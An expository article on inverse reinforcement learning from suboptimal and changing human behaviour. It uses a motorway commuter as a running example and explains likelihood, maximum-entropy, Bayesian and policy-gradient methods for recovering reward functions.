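# Inverse reinforcement learning from suboptimal and changing human behaviour, and the gradient-based methods that recover rewards

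## What inverse reinforcement learning infers, and from what

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. The agent may be a person, an animal or a machine. IRL takes a record of the agent's behaviour and produces a reward function, which assigns a number to how much the agent gains from each action in each situation. Researchers use IRL to model animal behaviour, to teach robots tasks whose goals are hard to write down, and to study what people want. Economists pursue a similar aim, and Rawat and Rust (2026) describe in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* how a branch of econometrics independently arrived at much the same mathematics.

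The name comes from reversing reinforcement learning, in which a programmer supplies the reward and the machine learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as possible. Classical work on the inverse problem assumed the observed agent was an expert who acts optimally, or nearly so, for one fixed reward. People rarely fit that description because they make mistakes, misjudge the future, learn as they go and change their minds.

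### A driver as a decision process

A commuter on a three-lane motorway chooses every second whether to keep or change lanes and whether to speed up or brake. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) calls the Markov decision process (MDP) by far the most popular model of the observed agent. An MDP describes the commuter's decision problem with five parts. The states are the situations she can be in, defined by her lane, her speed and the gaps around her. The actions are her options. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action, including the chance that the car behind closes the gap. The reward function R(s,a) gives what she gains from taking action a in state s. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward two seconds away counts 0.81 times as much as the same reward now.

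Her policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A set of numbers, the policy parameters θ, fixes the policy; one of them might set how readily she changes lane when the car in front slows down. Each drive produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards along a trajectory, and its expected value under the policy is

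J(θ) = E[ R(s₀,a₀) + γ R(s₁,a₁) + γ² R(s₂,a₂) + … ]

where E averages over chance in the traffic and in her own choices. An optimal policy is one that makes J as large as possible.

Suppose a camera records her drives. She is the demonstrator, and the recorded trajectories are the demonstrations. They contain her states and actions but no rewards. We can see from the footage that she pulled out from behind a lorry, but not whether she wanted to save time or disliked looking at it.

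### The inverse problem

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, posed the problem of determining the reward function that an agent is optimising. The inputs are measurements of the agent's behaviour over time and of what it senses, and a model of its physical environment. He had in mind, among other things, computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are difficult to specify by hand.

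Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, formulated the problem in terms of MDPs as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal and derived three algorithms. Two require the demonstrator's entire policy, while the third uses a finite set of trajectories, which is all an observer of a real driver would have.

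There is a simpler way to use the same recordings. Behavioural cloning fits a policy to the demonstrations by supervised learning, with the states as inputs and the actions as the labels to predict, and involves no reward at all. It chooses the parameters under which the recorded actions are most probable:

θ̂ = the θ that maximises Σ log π(a | s, θ)

where the sum runs over every recorded pair of state and action, and π(a | s, θ) is the probability of action a in state s. If the only aim is to drive as the commuter drives, on the same road and in the same traffic, cloning may be enough.

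The argument for inferring a reward instead of only copying the policy, which Arora and Doshi credit to Russell, is that a reward can carry over to new conditions. A policy is a list of responses to one environment. Even a slight change, such as noisier transitions, can make it useless, and there is no straightforward way to revise it. If the motorway gains a fourth lane, a cloned policy contains no sensible response to it, but someone who knows how the commuter trades speed against safety can compute what she would do there.

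Economists rely on this kind of transfer when they predict the effects of untried laws. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied so little that past data show little about what a cut would do, and a policy cloned from them could not predict it. Rawat and Rust report that Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish consumers' preferences under the existing tax, then computed how the same consumers would behave under other rates. In the model, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol raised the welfare of most citizens, increased total revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

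Rawat and Rust's other example concerns route choice. Researchers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on this reward improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. This is good evidence that the inferred preferences are useful for choosing routes, but it does not establish that they are the travellers' real reasons.

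An inferred reward may also transfer badly because the dynamics of some environments amplify small differences between it and the true reward (*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, 2022). A small error that did no harm on the old road may therefore cause bad driving on the new one. How much this matters depends on what the reward is for. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that a false reward is acceptable to someone who only wants to imitate a demonstrator, as long as it helps the imitation, but not to someone who wants to know the demonstrator's preferences.

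### Linear rewards, feature expectations and the policy gradient

An observer cannot search through every conceivable reward function, so most methods begin by restricting the candidates. The commonest restriction is a linear reward. The researcher picks measurable quantities that might matter to the demonstrator, the reward features φ, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(s,a) = ω₁φ₁(s,a) + ω₂φ₂(s,a) + … + ωₖφₖ(s,a)

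The observer knows the features and wants to find the weights ω. For the commuter, φ₁ might record whether she is travelling at her preferred speed and φ₂ whether she is squeezing into a tight gap. Arora and Doshi describe a well-known application to helicopter flight in which an expert pilot's preferences ranged over 24 features. The choice of features limits what the observer can infer. If the commuter cares about scenery but no feature measures it, no set of weights will reveal that preference.

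The feature expectations ψ(θ) are the expected discounted sums of the features under a policy:

ψ(θ) = E[ φ(s₀,a₀) + γ φ(s₁,a₁) + γ² φ(s₂,a₂) + … ]

Feature expectations summarise what a policy brings about, regardless of how much each feature is worth. With a linear reward, the expected return is the weights times the feature expectations, J = ω₁ψ₁ + … + ωₖψₖ, so two policies with equal feature expectations earn equal expected returns whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng (2004) used this fact in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm produces a policy that performs close to the expert's under the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward.

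The policy gradient is the derivative of the expected return with respect to the policy parameters. It gives the direction in which a small change of policy would raise the return fastest. In ordinary reinforcement learning, Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, use it to improve a policy step by step. For a linear reward it takes a convenient form:

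∇J(θ) = ∇ψ(θ) ω

Here ∇ψ(θ) is the Jacobian of the feature expectations, a matrix showing how each feature expectation changes with each policy parameter. It depends on the policy and the environment but not on the weights, which only multiply it.

Suppose the commuter is stuck behind a lorry and looks three seconds ahead, with γ = 0.9. Her policy has one parameter θ, the probability that she pulls out. If she stays, both features are zero. If she pulls out, she immediately squeezes into a tight gap, which scores −1 on φ₂, then travels at her preferred speed for the next two seconds, which scores 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 on φ₁ after discounting. Her feature expectations are therefore 1.71θ and −θ, her expected return is θ(1.71ω₁ − ω₂), and the policy gradient is 1.71ω₁ − ω₂. With both weights at 0.5, the gradient is 0.355. Because it is positive, her expected return rises with θ, and the optimal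 policy is to pull out every time.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the weights from her behaviour. An observer who sees her pull out every time and assumes she acts optimally learns only that ω₁ is at least about 0.58 times ω₂. Both equal weights and weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would explain her behaviour.

Even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not single out one reward, a point that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) credit to Russell in 1998. A constant reward, such as zero everywhere, makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour. Multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding the same constant to it everywhere, leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The arbitrary scale is harmless, and researchers often remove it by requiring the weights to sum to one. But that convention does not determine whether the commuter's weight on speed is 0.5 or 0.9.

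### The three parts of a method

Every IRL method combines a class of candidate rewards, a behaviour model and a fitting procedure. The behaviour model is the assumed rule that turns a reward into behaviour, and an action is evidence about a reward only given such a rule. For example, a lane change indicates that a driver wants speed only if we assume that people who want speed tend to change lanes.

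Ng and Russell's first algorithm searches over all tables that assign a reward to each state, and it assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally. It solves a linear program, an optimisation with linear constraints, to find the reward that maximises the total margin by which the demonstrator's action beats the next-best action, with a preference for small rewards. Abbeel and Ng also assume an expert who tries to maximise reward, but they consider only linear rewards. Their algorithm computes the best policy for the current weights, compares that policy's feature expectations with the expert's, adjusts the weights and repeats. In dynamic discrete choice, the econometric tradition that Rawat and Rust survey, the decision maker optimises while responding to shocks that the researcher does not see, and the researcher commonly fits the reward by maximising the probability of the observed choices.

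Arora and Doshi find that many of these procedures share a template: guess a reward, solve the MDP for it, compare the resulting behaviour with the demonstrations, and correct the guess. Solving the MDP takes the most computation because it is repeated for every new guess. If five quantities describe the traffic around the commuter and the observer divides each into 20 levels, the MDP has 3.2 million states. Some gradient-based methods are appealing partly because they avoid this step.

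The behaviour model is harder to improve than the fitting procedure. Skalse and Abate observe that a full account of how human preferences produce human behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. Most IRL algorithms instead assume some form of noisy optimality, in which the demonstrator usually chooses well but sometimes does not. A mismatch between the assumed behaviour model and the demonstrator's actual behaviour is called misspecification. Any realistic application to people will involve some misspecification, so it is useful to distinguish its kinds.

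### How people depart from optimal, fixed behaviour

Some errors are random. The commuter glances at her mirror too briefly and misses a gap she would have taken, then takes it the next day. Over many drives, such slips scatter around her preferred choice, and more data help. But they still cause problems for a method that assumes perfect optimality. If she pulls out nine times in ten from exactly the same state, the only weights that make both choices optimal are those that make her indifferent, with ω₂ equal to 1.71ω₁. A strong preference with an occasional slip would then be mistaken for no preference. Some of her choices may also look random only because the observer lacks information. Rawat and Rust explain that economists treat variable choices as the optimal response to something the decision maker sees and the researcher does not, such as a driver ahead looking at his phone.

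Systematic bias pushes behaviour the same way every time. Most work in IRL assumes exponential discounting, in which each further second of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor γ. Skalse and Abate cite a large body of behavioural research which suggests that people are better described by hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. Each morning the commuter plans to move over well before her exit, but when the exit is close, one more overtaking manoeuvre looks worth it, so she cuts across at the last moment and regrets it. An observer who assumes exponential discounting may conclude that she cares little for a calm exit. More recordings do not correct the mistake, because they all contain the same bias.

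A demonstrator may still be learning while being observed. Someone who has just moved to the city tries each lane for a few days to find out which one queues at the junction. Several of those choices are poor by her own reward, but she has to make them to compare the lanes, so a week in the slowest lane does not show that she prefers slow lanes. Rawat and Rust describe the same need to explore in Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action from experience. It is certain to reach the right values only if the learner keeps trying every action in every state, including the bad ones.

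Goals also change. Suppose the commuter is driving for comfort, but halfway to work she hears that her child is ill, turns round, and starts driving for speed. The moment when one reward replaces another is called a change point. A single reward fitted to the whole trip would be a compromise between comfort and speed that didn't match her goals at any point in the trip.

A demonstrator is non-stationary when their policy changes while the observer is watching. This can happen because they are learning or because their goal has changed, and the observer may not be able to tell which from the recordings. Suppose that over a month the commuter drifts from the middle lane to the slow one. She may have learned that the slow lane moves better near her exit, with no change in her reward, or she may have started to care about fuel. The lane changes could be identical in both cases, so to tell them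 apart the observer needs an assumption about how people learn or evidence from outside the recordings.

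## Fitting a reward by raising the likelihood of the demonstrations

If a driver pulls out nine times in ten from the same state, the assumption of perfect optimality implies that she is indifferent between pulling out and waiting. A probabilistic behaviour model avoids this by giving every action some probability and better actions more, so she can strongly prefer pulling out and still occasionally wait by mistake. The observer then searches for the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable. Behavioural cloning also maximises the probability of the recorded actions, but it adjusts the policy directly instead of adjusting the reward and using a planning algorithm to compute the resulting policy.

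### Noisy choice and the coefficient β

The standard model of this kind is Boltzmann-rational choice. It starts from the Q-value of an action, Q(s,a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes action a with probability

π(a|s) = exp(β Q(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s,b))

where the sum runs over all available actions b. The rationality coefficient β sets how closely choices follow values. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the demonstrator comes ever closer to always taking the best one.

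For the commuter behind the lorry, pulling out is worth 1.71ω₁ − ω₂ more than staying. With both weights at 0.5, the difference is 0.355, and the model predicts that she pulls out 59 per cent of the time if β is 1 and 90 per cent if β is 6.2. The model also predicts 90 per cent with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 if β is 1.5.

Economists derive the formula without assuming that people are careless or make mistakes. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, each action has an extra payoff that depends on things only the decision maker can see, and she always takes the action with the highest total payoff. If these hidden payoffs follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail, her choice probabilities have exactly the Boltzmann form, and β is the inverse of the distribution's scale. Rawat and Rust also mention a derivation in which learning about the options takes effort or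 money, so people learn only as much as is worthwhile. Under either account, a low β isn't evidence of poor judgement. It may mean only that the researcher knows little about the person's circumstances, or that learning more would have taken her too much effort or money.

### Eighty choices out of a hundred

Suppose a person chooses between A and B 100 times and picks A 80 times. The choice has no later consequences, so the Q-values are just the two rewards. Write Δ for the reward of A minus the reward of B. The model gives A the probability

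p = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

and the log-likelihood of the 100 choices is

L(Δ) = 80 log p + 20 log(1 − p)

Its derivative with respect to Δ simplifies to

dL/dΔ = β(80 − 100p) = 100β(0.8 − p)

The gradient is the number of times the person chose A minus the number the current reward predicts, all multiplied by β. With β = 1 and a starting reward difference Δ of 0, the model predicts an even split and the gradient is 100(0.8 − 0.5) = 30. A step of 0.01 times the gradient moves Δ to 0.3. This raises p to 0.574 and lowers the gradient to 22.6, so the next step moves Δ to about 0.53. The steps shrink as the predicted count approaches 80 and stop when p = 0.8, at Δ = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39.

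If the observer had assumed β = 2, the same choices would have given a difference of 0.69, because the data determine only the product of β and Δ. This doesn't affect predictions of further choices between A and B, but it matters for comparisons between people. Suppose a second person picks A 95 times in 100. If β is again 1, the estimated difference is ln 19, or 2.94. She may prefer A about twice as strongly as the first person does, or she may choose about twice as carefully.

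The method also needs some inconsistency in the person's choices to reach a finite estimate. If the person picks A all 100 times, the gradient is 100(1 − p), which is positive for every finite Δ, so the estimated difference keeps growing as long as the algorithm runs. Researchers have to stop this growth by limiting the size of the weights or by adding a prior, which is an assumption about which rewards are plausible before seeing any data.

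### Maximum entropy over whole routes

Most behaviour consists of long chains of decisions, so *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applied the probabilistic idea to whole paths. It addressed an ambiguity in Abbeel and Ng's approach of matching the demonstrator's feature expectations. When the demonstrator is suboptimal, many mixtures of policies match those expectations, and matching alone doesn't determine which one to choose.

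Ziebart and colleagues choose among the candidates by the principle of maximum entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Of all the distributions over paths that match the observed feature totals, they take the most even one, because any other would express preferences among paths that the features do not imply. When actions have certain outcomes, the solution is

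P(ζ) = exp(ω·f_ζ) / Z(ω)

Here ζ is a path, f_ζ is the total of each feature along it, and ω·f_ζ is the path's reward. The normalising constant Z(ω) is the sum of exp(ω·f) over all possible paths. A path's probability rises exponentially with its reward, so paths with equal reward are equally probable. The formula contains no β because the overall size of the weights has the same effect.

The gradient follows in three steps. Taking the logarithm of the probability of one demonstrated path gives

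log P(ζ) = ω·f_ζ − log Z(ω)

The derivative of the first term with respect to ω is f_ζ, the observed feature totals. The derivative of log Z(ω) is the sum over all paths of f multiplied by exp(ω·f)/Z(ω). But exp(ω·f)/Z(ω) is the probability of a path, so this sum is the average feature total that the current reward predicts. For m demonstrations, therefore,

∇L(ω) = (observed feature totals) − m × (predicted average feature totals)

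If taxi drivers make three left turns on an average trip and the current weights predict five, the gradient for left turns is −2 per trip, and the update lowers the weight on left turns. The 80/20 example is the simplest case of the same rule. At the optimum, the observed and predicted totals agree, so by Abbeel and Ng's argument the fitted policy gets as much reward as the demonstrator under any weights on those features. When each action has a certain outcome, the likelihood also has no inferior local peaks where gradient ascent could get stuck.

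Matching the totals does not guarantee sensible weights, as the commuter's case shows. She pulls out on nine drives in ten, so her average feature totals are 1.54 for speed and −0.9 for tight gaps. Weights of zero predict an even split, with totals of 0.855 and −0.5. The gradient per drive is 0.68 and −0.4, so each update raises the weight on speed and lowers the weight on tight gaps. The algorithm stops at weights of about 0.96 and −0.56, which reproduce her nine-in-ten rate. Because squeezing into a gap scores −1, the negative weight implies that she enjoys it. Her drives never separate gaining speed from taking a tight gap, so gradient ascent from zero attributes her choices to both. Footage of her declining tight gaps that would gain her no speed would correct the mistake.

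A model of whole paths and a model of single actions can predict different behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally rewarding routes from one place to another, two of which share their first stretch of road. Their whole-path model gives each route a probability of one third. Boltzmann choice at each junction gives the separate route one half and the other two a quarter each, because the driver first chooses between two roads of equal value. On the return trip, the junctions come in a different order and the junction model's probabilities change. An observer who uses this model could mistake an effect of the road layout for a driver's preference.

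To handle uncertain outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that assumes randomness in the environment has a limited effect on behaviour. Rawat and Rust point out that this approximation favours risky actions. Suppose one road always yields a reward of 1 and another yields 0 or 2 with equal chance. The approximation weights each action by its average exponentiated reward, which is 2.72 for the safe road and 4.19 for the risky one. It therefore predicts that a driver takes the risky road 61 per cent of the time, although both roads have the same average reward. A driver who takes each road half the time would appear to dislike something about the risky road.

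Maximum causal entropy, which Ziebart and others introduced in 2010, fixes this by counting only the randomness in the demonstrator's choices, not the randomness in the outcomes. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation at the time. The gradient is still the observed feature totals minus the predicted ones. The policy is a Boltzmann policy on "soft" Q-values, which are calculated on the assumption that the demonstrator will keep choosing noisily. This makes the method almost identical to the economists' model with hidden Gumbel payoffs, as Rawat and Rust show.

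### Why every step needs a planner

The observed half of the gradient is computed by counting over the demonstrations. The predicted half depends on what someone with the current reward would do in every state, which changes whenever the weights change. Listing all paths is impractical because their number grows exponentially with their length, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the prediction in two passes.

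The backward pass works from the end of the trip back to the origin. For each state, it adds up the exponentiated rewards of all the routes onward, using the sums already computed for the neighbouring states. The probability of each action is the share of the state's sum that comes from routes starting with that action. The forward pass then starts at the origin and uses these probabilities to calculate how often the driver would visit each state. Multiplying each state's visits by its features and adding up the results gives the predicted feature totals.

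Both passes cover the whole state space, and the observer repeats them for every update of the weights. According to Rawat and Rust, the number of operations in one sweep is, in the general case, proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For the motorway with 3.2 million states, that is about ten trillion operations per action, unless most transitions are impossible. Road networks are manageable because each road leads to only a few others.

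Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 states. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. They fitted one set of weights to a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from origin and destination.

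| Model | Route distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann choice at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy over routes | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum margin is an earlier approach that looks for a reward under which the demonstrated route scores clearly higher than all others, and it struggles when drivers are inconsistent. Rawat and Rust summarise the result as nearly 80 per cent of paths predicted correctly, but the original figure is a share of distance, and only about half of the trips were close to fully correct. Inferring preferences gains about six percentage points over assuming that drivers take the fastest route, while modelling whole routes instead of junctions adds much less. The test is also weaker evidence about noisy behaviour than it might have been, because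 the researchers first discarded roughly 30 per cent of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy.

### Passing the gradient through the planner

An observer who prefers Boltzmann choice at each action has to differentiate the Q-values themselves. For a set of recorded pairs of state and action, the gradient of the log-likelihood is

∇L(ω) = β Σ [ ∇Q(s,a) − Σ_b π(b|s) ∇Q(s,b) ]

∇Q(s,a) measures how the value of an action changes with the reward weights. It is awkward to compute because a Q-value contains a maximum over actions at every future step, and this maximum is not differentiable where two actions tie.

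Neu and Szepesvári (2007), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, proved that the kinks are rare enough to ignore. For almost every set of weights the derivative exists, and it satisfies an equation of the same form as the one for Q-values:

∇Q(s,a) = ∇R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) ∇Q(s′,a*)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and a* is the best action in s′. A small change in the weights leaves the best plan as it was and changes only what the plan is worth. For a linear reward, ∇R(s,a) is the vector of features, so ∇Q(s,a) is the expected discounted total of each feature after taking action a and then following the best plan. The log-likelihood gradient is then once more a comparison of observed and predicted features, made separately at each decision. A program that can evaluate a policy can compute the derivative by treating each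 feature in turn as if it were the reward.

Neu and Szepesvári used this derivative to minimise the squared difference between the fitted policy and the demonstrator's recorded choice frequencies, a criterion close to likelihood. They also replaced the ordinary gradient with the natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the policy rather than the weights. Suppose the observer of the commuter measures gaps in feet instead of metres. The feature becomes 3.28 times larger, the gradient for its weight grows by the same factor, and an ordinary gradient update has almost 11 times the effect on behaviour. With very small steps, the natural gradient passes through the same sequence of policies in either unit. This addresses one of their complaints about Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, that it needs the correct scale of every feature in advance. In tests on two artificial problems,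 they found their method more reliable and efficient than some of its predecessors.

In *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, Babes, Marivate and colleagues (2011) applied plain gradient ascent to the likelihood of the trajectories and reported that it quickly identified unknown rewards. They used it in a method that sorts demonstrations by goal, and tried it on a human driver in a simple highway simulator.

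Smoothing the maximum removes the kinks altogether. Li, Sui and Burdick (2017), in *Bellman Gradient Iteration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put one of two smooth functions in its place. The p-norm raises each value to the power k, adds the results and takes the k-th root, and it requires positive values. The generalised soft maximum is

log( exp(k Q₁) + exp(k Q₂) + … ) / k

For two actions worth 1 and 2, the soft maximum is 2.31 when k = 1 and within 0.00001 of the true maximum, 2, when k = 10. Li and colleagues prove that the error of both functions shrinks towards zero as k grows.

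The algorithm then makes repeated sweeps over the states, calculating each state's value and, by the chain rule, how that value changes with each reward parameter. With the soft maximum, the derivative of a state's value is a weighted average of the derivatives of its actions' values, with better actions given more weight. An action that is nearly the best therefore still contributes, whereas under a true maximum it would contribute nothing.

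The parameter β governs how reliably the demonstrator picks the action with the higher value, while k governs how she values each action. The value of a road depends only on the best route onward when k is large, but a small k makes it depend on the other routes too and brings the model close to maximum entropy over paths. Li and colleagues set β to 1 when nothing is known about the demonstrator and choose k by trial. They run the search from several random starting points because the smoothed likelihood can have more than one peak.

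Li and colleagues test their method in two simulations. In one, a robot in a car park infers where the exit is from the movements of cars, which act at random 30 per cent of the time. In the other, the reward depends on the distance to coloured objects in a way that no linear function can represent exactly. They report that their method, restricted to a linear reward, was about as accurate as a leading method with a non-linear one.

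In *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bellman Gradient Iteration*, Li and Burdick (2017) adapted the procedure to observations that arrive one at a time. The program predicts the next action from the current reward, observes what the person does, takes one gradient step to make that action more probable, and then discards the observation. They intended the method for long-term monitoring of patients' movements and for household robots whose owners' preferences may change.

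For the 80/20 chooser, with β = 1 and a constant learning rate of 0.1, an estimate of 1.39 rises by 0.02 whenever the person picks A and falls by 0.08 whenever she picks B. She picks A four times as often as B, so these changes cancel on average and the estimate keeps fluctuating around 1.39. Three Bs in a row lower it by about 0.24. With a higher learning rate, the estimate adjusts sooner to a real change of preference but also shifts too much after chance runs. Li and Burdick prove that the method converges to the neighbourhood of a local optimum, and in two simulated environments its accuracy rose with more observations.

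### Shortening the inner loop

Solving the planning problem is an inner loop within the search for the reward. For decades, econometricians have looked for ways to shorten that loop, and Rawat and Rust describe several.

An estimator that Hotz and Miller published in 1993 takes the demonstrator's future behaviour from the data. If the recordings show that the commuter pulls out 90 per cent of the time in a certain state, the observer can assume that she will continue at that rate and need not compute it from a reward. The observer then finds the expected feature totals after each action by solving one system of linear equations per feature, plus one more for the unseen payoffs. After that, a simple statistical fit gives the reward weights without further planning. The method loses precision because the commuter's observed frequencies are unreliable in states she rarely visits, and their errors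 pass into the weights.

In 2002, Aguirregabiria and Mira reduced this loss by alternating between fitting the reward and computing the policy it implies. The first fit uses the observed frequencies, and each later fit uses the most recently computed policy instead. If the process converges, it gives the same answer as solving the planning problem in full at every step. Rawat and Rust also cite a 2026 method by Oğuz and Bray that removes the inner loop by using a different form of the planning equations, with reported speed-ups of up to a thousand times.

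Machine learning researchers more often stop the inner loop before it finishes. Each update changes the reward only slightly, so the previous policy is already nearly right, and a few rounds of improvement bring it close enough. Guided cost learning, a 2016 method for robots with continuous movements, works this way. It estimates the predicted half of the gradient from sampled trajectories, which it reweights because the policy that produced them does not yet match the current reward. It also replaces hand-picked features with a neural network.

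Adversarial methods replace the feature totals with a classifier that learns to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the current policy's. The policy improves until the classifier can no longer tell them apart. This can produce excellent imitation but a poor reward. Rawat and Rust recount an experiment with a simulated four-legged ant in which the experimenters disabled two legs after training. The ant trained by generative adversarial imitation learning failed completely, while one trained with a variant that separates the reward from the effects of the environment learned to crawl. This variant is proven to recover the true reward, up to a constant, only when the environment has no randomness and the reward does not depend on the action.

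### A distribution over rewards

Bayesian methods return a probability for every candidate reward, whereas the algorithms so far return a single reward, however little data they have. They multiply a prior over rewards by the Boltzmann likelihood of the demonstrations and normalise the product to get the posterior. For the 80/20 chooser with β = 1 and a flat prior, the posterior is roughly a bell curve centred near 1.39 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so the reward difference probably lies between 0.9 and 1.9. With 10,000 choices in the same proportion, the range would be ten times narrower. This precision depends on knowing β. If β could be anything from 0.5 to 2, differences from 0.69 to 2.77 all fit equally well, however many choices the observer records.

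Ramachandran and Amir introduced Bayesian IRL in 2007 with a sampling algorithm that moves through the space of rewards and visits the more probable regions more often. It has to solve a planning problem for every reward it visits, which restricts it to small environments.

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by searching over Q-values instead of rewards. Computing Q-values from a reward requires planning, but computing a reward from Q-values takes one subtraction:

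R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ × (expected value of the best action in the next state)

If pulling out is worth 1.5 in total, the next state is worth 1.0 and γ is 0.9, the immediate reward must be 0.6. The Boltzmann likelihood needs only Q-values, so the algorithm can check candidate Q-values against the demonstrations without planning.

Bajgar and colleagues' method, QVIRL, uses a neural network that gives each Q-value a mean, a standard deviation and a correlation with the others. The correlations matter because adding the same amount to every Q-value in a state leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so the observer may be very unsure of each value but quite sure of the differences. Training balances making the demonstrations probable against keeping the implied distribution over rewards close to the prior. The maximum of several uncertain values has no simple formula, so they approximate it by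 combining actions two at a time.

The first experiment tested whether QVIRL's stated uncertainty was accurate, using 100 random grids of 64 squares. For each grid, the method received only five demonstrations of five steps each, from a demonstrator with β = 2. QVIRL's 90 per cent intervals contained a square's true reward 90.1 per cent of the time, compared with 88.8 per cent for a much slower sampling method used as the reference and 52.1 per cent for AVRIL, an earlier fast method. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour 100, policies based on the average inferred reward scored 70.8 for QVIRL, 75.4 for the reference and −22.2 for AVRIL.

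QVIRL's posterior was only slightly useful for making a policy cautious, although a well-judged posterior should help with this. Bajgar and colleagues trained a second policy to do well under the worst tenth of the rewards in QVIRL's posterior. On the worst tenth according to the reference method, this cautious policy scored 49.7 and the ordinary one 49.0, a difference well within the margin of error. The uncertainty was more useful for choosing the situations in which to request further demonstrations. With requests chosen this way, QVIRL learned almost as fast as the reference method on the grids, and in a simulated Moon landing it learned much faster than with random requests.

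QVIRL is also reportedly the first Bayesian method to learn from raw screen images. Given 20 demonstrations of each of two Atari games, it scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, a strong method that returns a single estimate, scored 20.0 and 740, and behavioural cloning scored 19.1 and 597. QVIRL estimates uncertainty while scoring only slightly below IQ-Learn, though in Pong behavioural cloning does nearly as well as both.

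The demonstrators on the grids and in the Atari games were programs that made Boltzmann-rational choices, as QVIRL assumes. The results show that QVIRL computes the posterior well when this behaviour model is correct. If the model is wrong, the same calculation can produce a narrow interval around a wrong reward.

### Which errors the model absorbs and which it misreads

The Boltzmann model handles mistakes well if they are independent and more frequent when the options are close in value, such as the commuter misjudging two nearly equal lanes. It also handles temporary circumstances that the observer cannot see, provided they are unrelated from one decision to the next.

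The model fits serious mistakes less well, because it makes them exponentially rare. Suppose that missing her exit lowers the commuter's reward by 10 units. With β = 1, the model predicts that she will miss it about once in 22,000 drives. If her phone rings at the wrong moment once in 20 drives and she misses the exit each time, the best-fitting penalty is ln 19, or 2.94. The observer concludes that she minds missing the exit less than a third as much as she actually does. More footage reinforces the wrong estimate, because the phone keeps distracting her at the same rate.

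Assuming a single β for all situations causes a related error, because people choose more reliably where they have experience. Suppose the commuter cares equally about avoiding queues on her usual road and on an unfamiliar one, and the better lane is worth 2 units more to her on both, but her β is 1 on the usual road and 0.5 on the unfamiliar one. She takes the better lane 88 per cent of the time on the usual road and 73 per cent on the unfamiliar one. An observer who assumes β = 1 on both will infer that queues on the unfamiliar road bother her half as much.

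The maximum-entropy model over routes can also recover the wrong reward when many routes are nearly the same. Suppose a city has two equally good corridors into it, one with a single route and the other with ten trivially different routes through side streets. The model gives all 11 routes equal probability, so it predicts that ten drivers in eleven will use the second corridor. If drivers split evenly between the corridors instead, fitting the model lowers the reward of each side-street route by ln 10, or about 2.3, relative to the single route. This looks like a dislike of the side streets, but the drivers just regard the ten variants as one choice.

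Errors that always push the same way, such as short-sighted planning or false beliefs about traffic, violate the model more deeply, and Rawat and Rust note that relatively little work has been done on inferring rewards from people who reason in these limited ways. The algorithm forces feature totals to match regardless of what caused the behaviour, so a match cannot expose any of these misreadings, but changing the stakes can. If the 80/20 chooser is Boltzmann-rational, doubling both rewards should square the odds from 4:1 to 16:1, so that she picks A 94 per cent of the time. If her slips don't depend on the stakes, she will still pick it 80 per cent of the time.

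## Finding the reward under which the demonstrator's policy gradient vanishes

Most likelihood methods need a planner to predict behaviour from each candidate reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Policy Gradient Minimization* (Pirotta and Restelli, 2016) introduces Gradient Inverse Reinforcement Learning (GIRL), which uses only the demonstrator's policy. If that policy is optimal for her reward, no small change to it can raise her expected return, so the policy gradient under that reward is zero. GIRL searches for the reward weights that bring the gradient as close to zero as possible.

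For a linear reward, the policy gradient is the Jacobian of the feature expectations multiplied by the weights, so the condition is

∇ψ(θ) ω = 0

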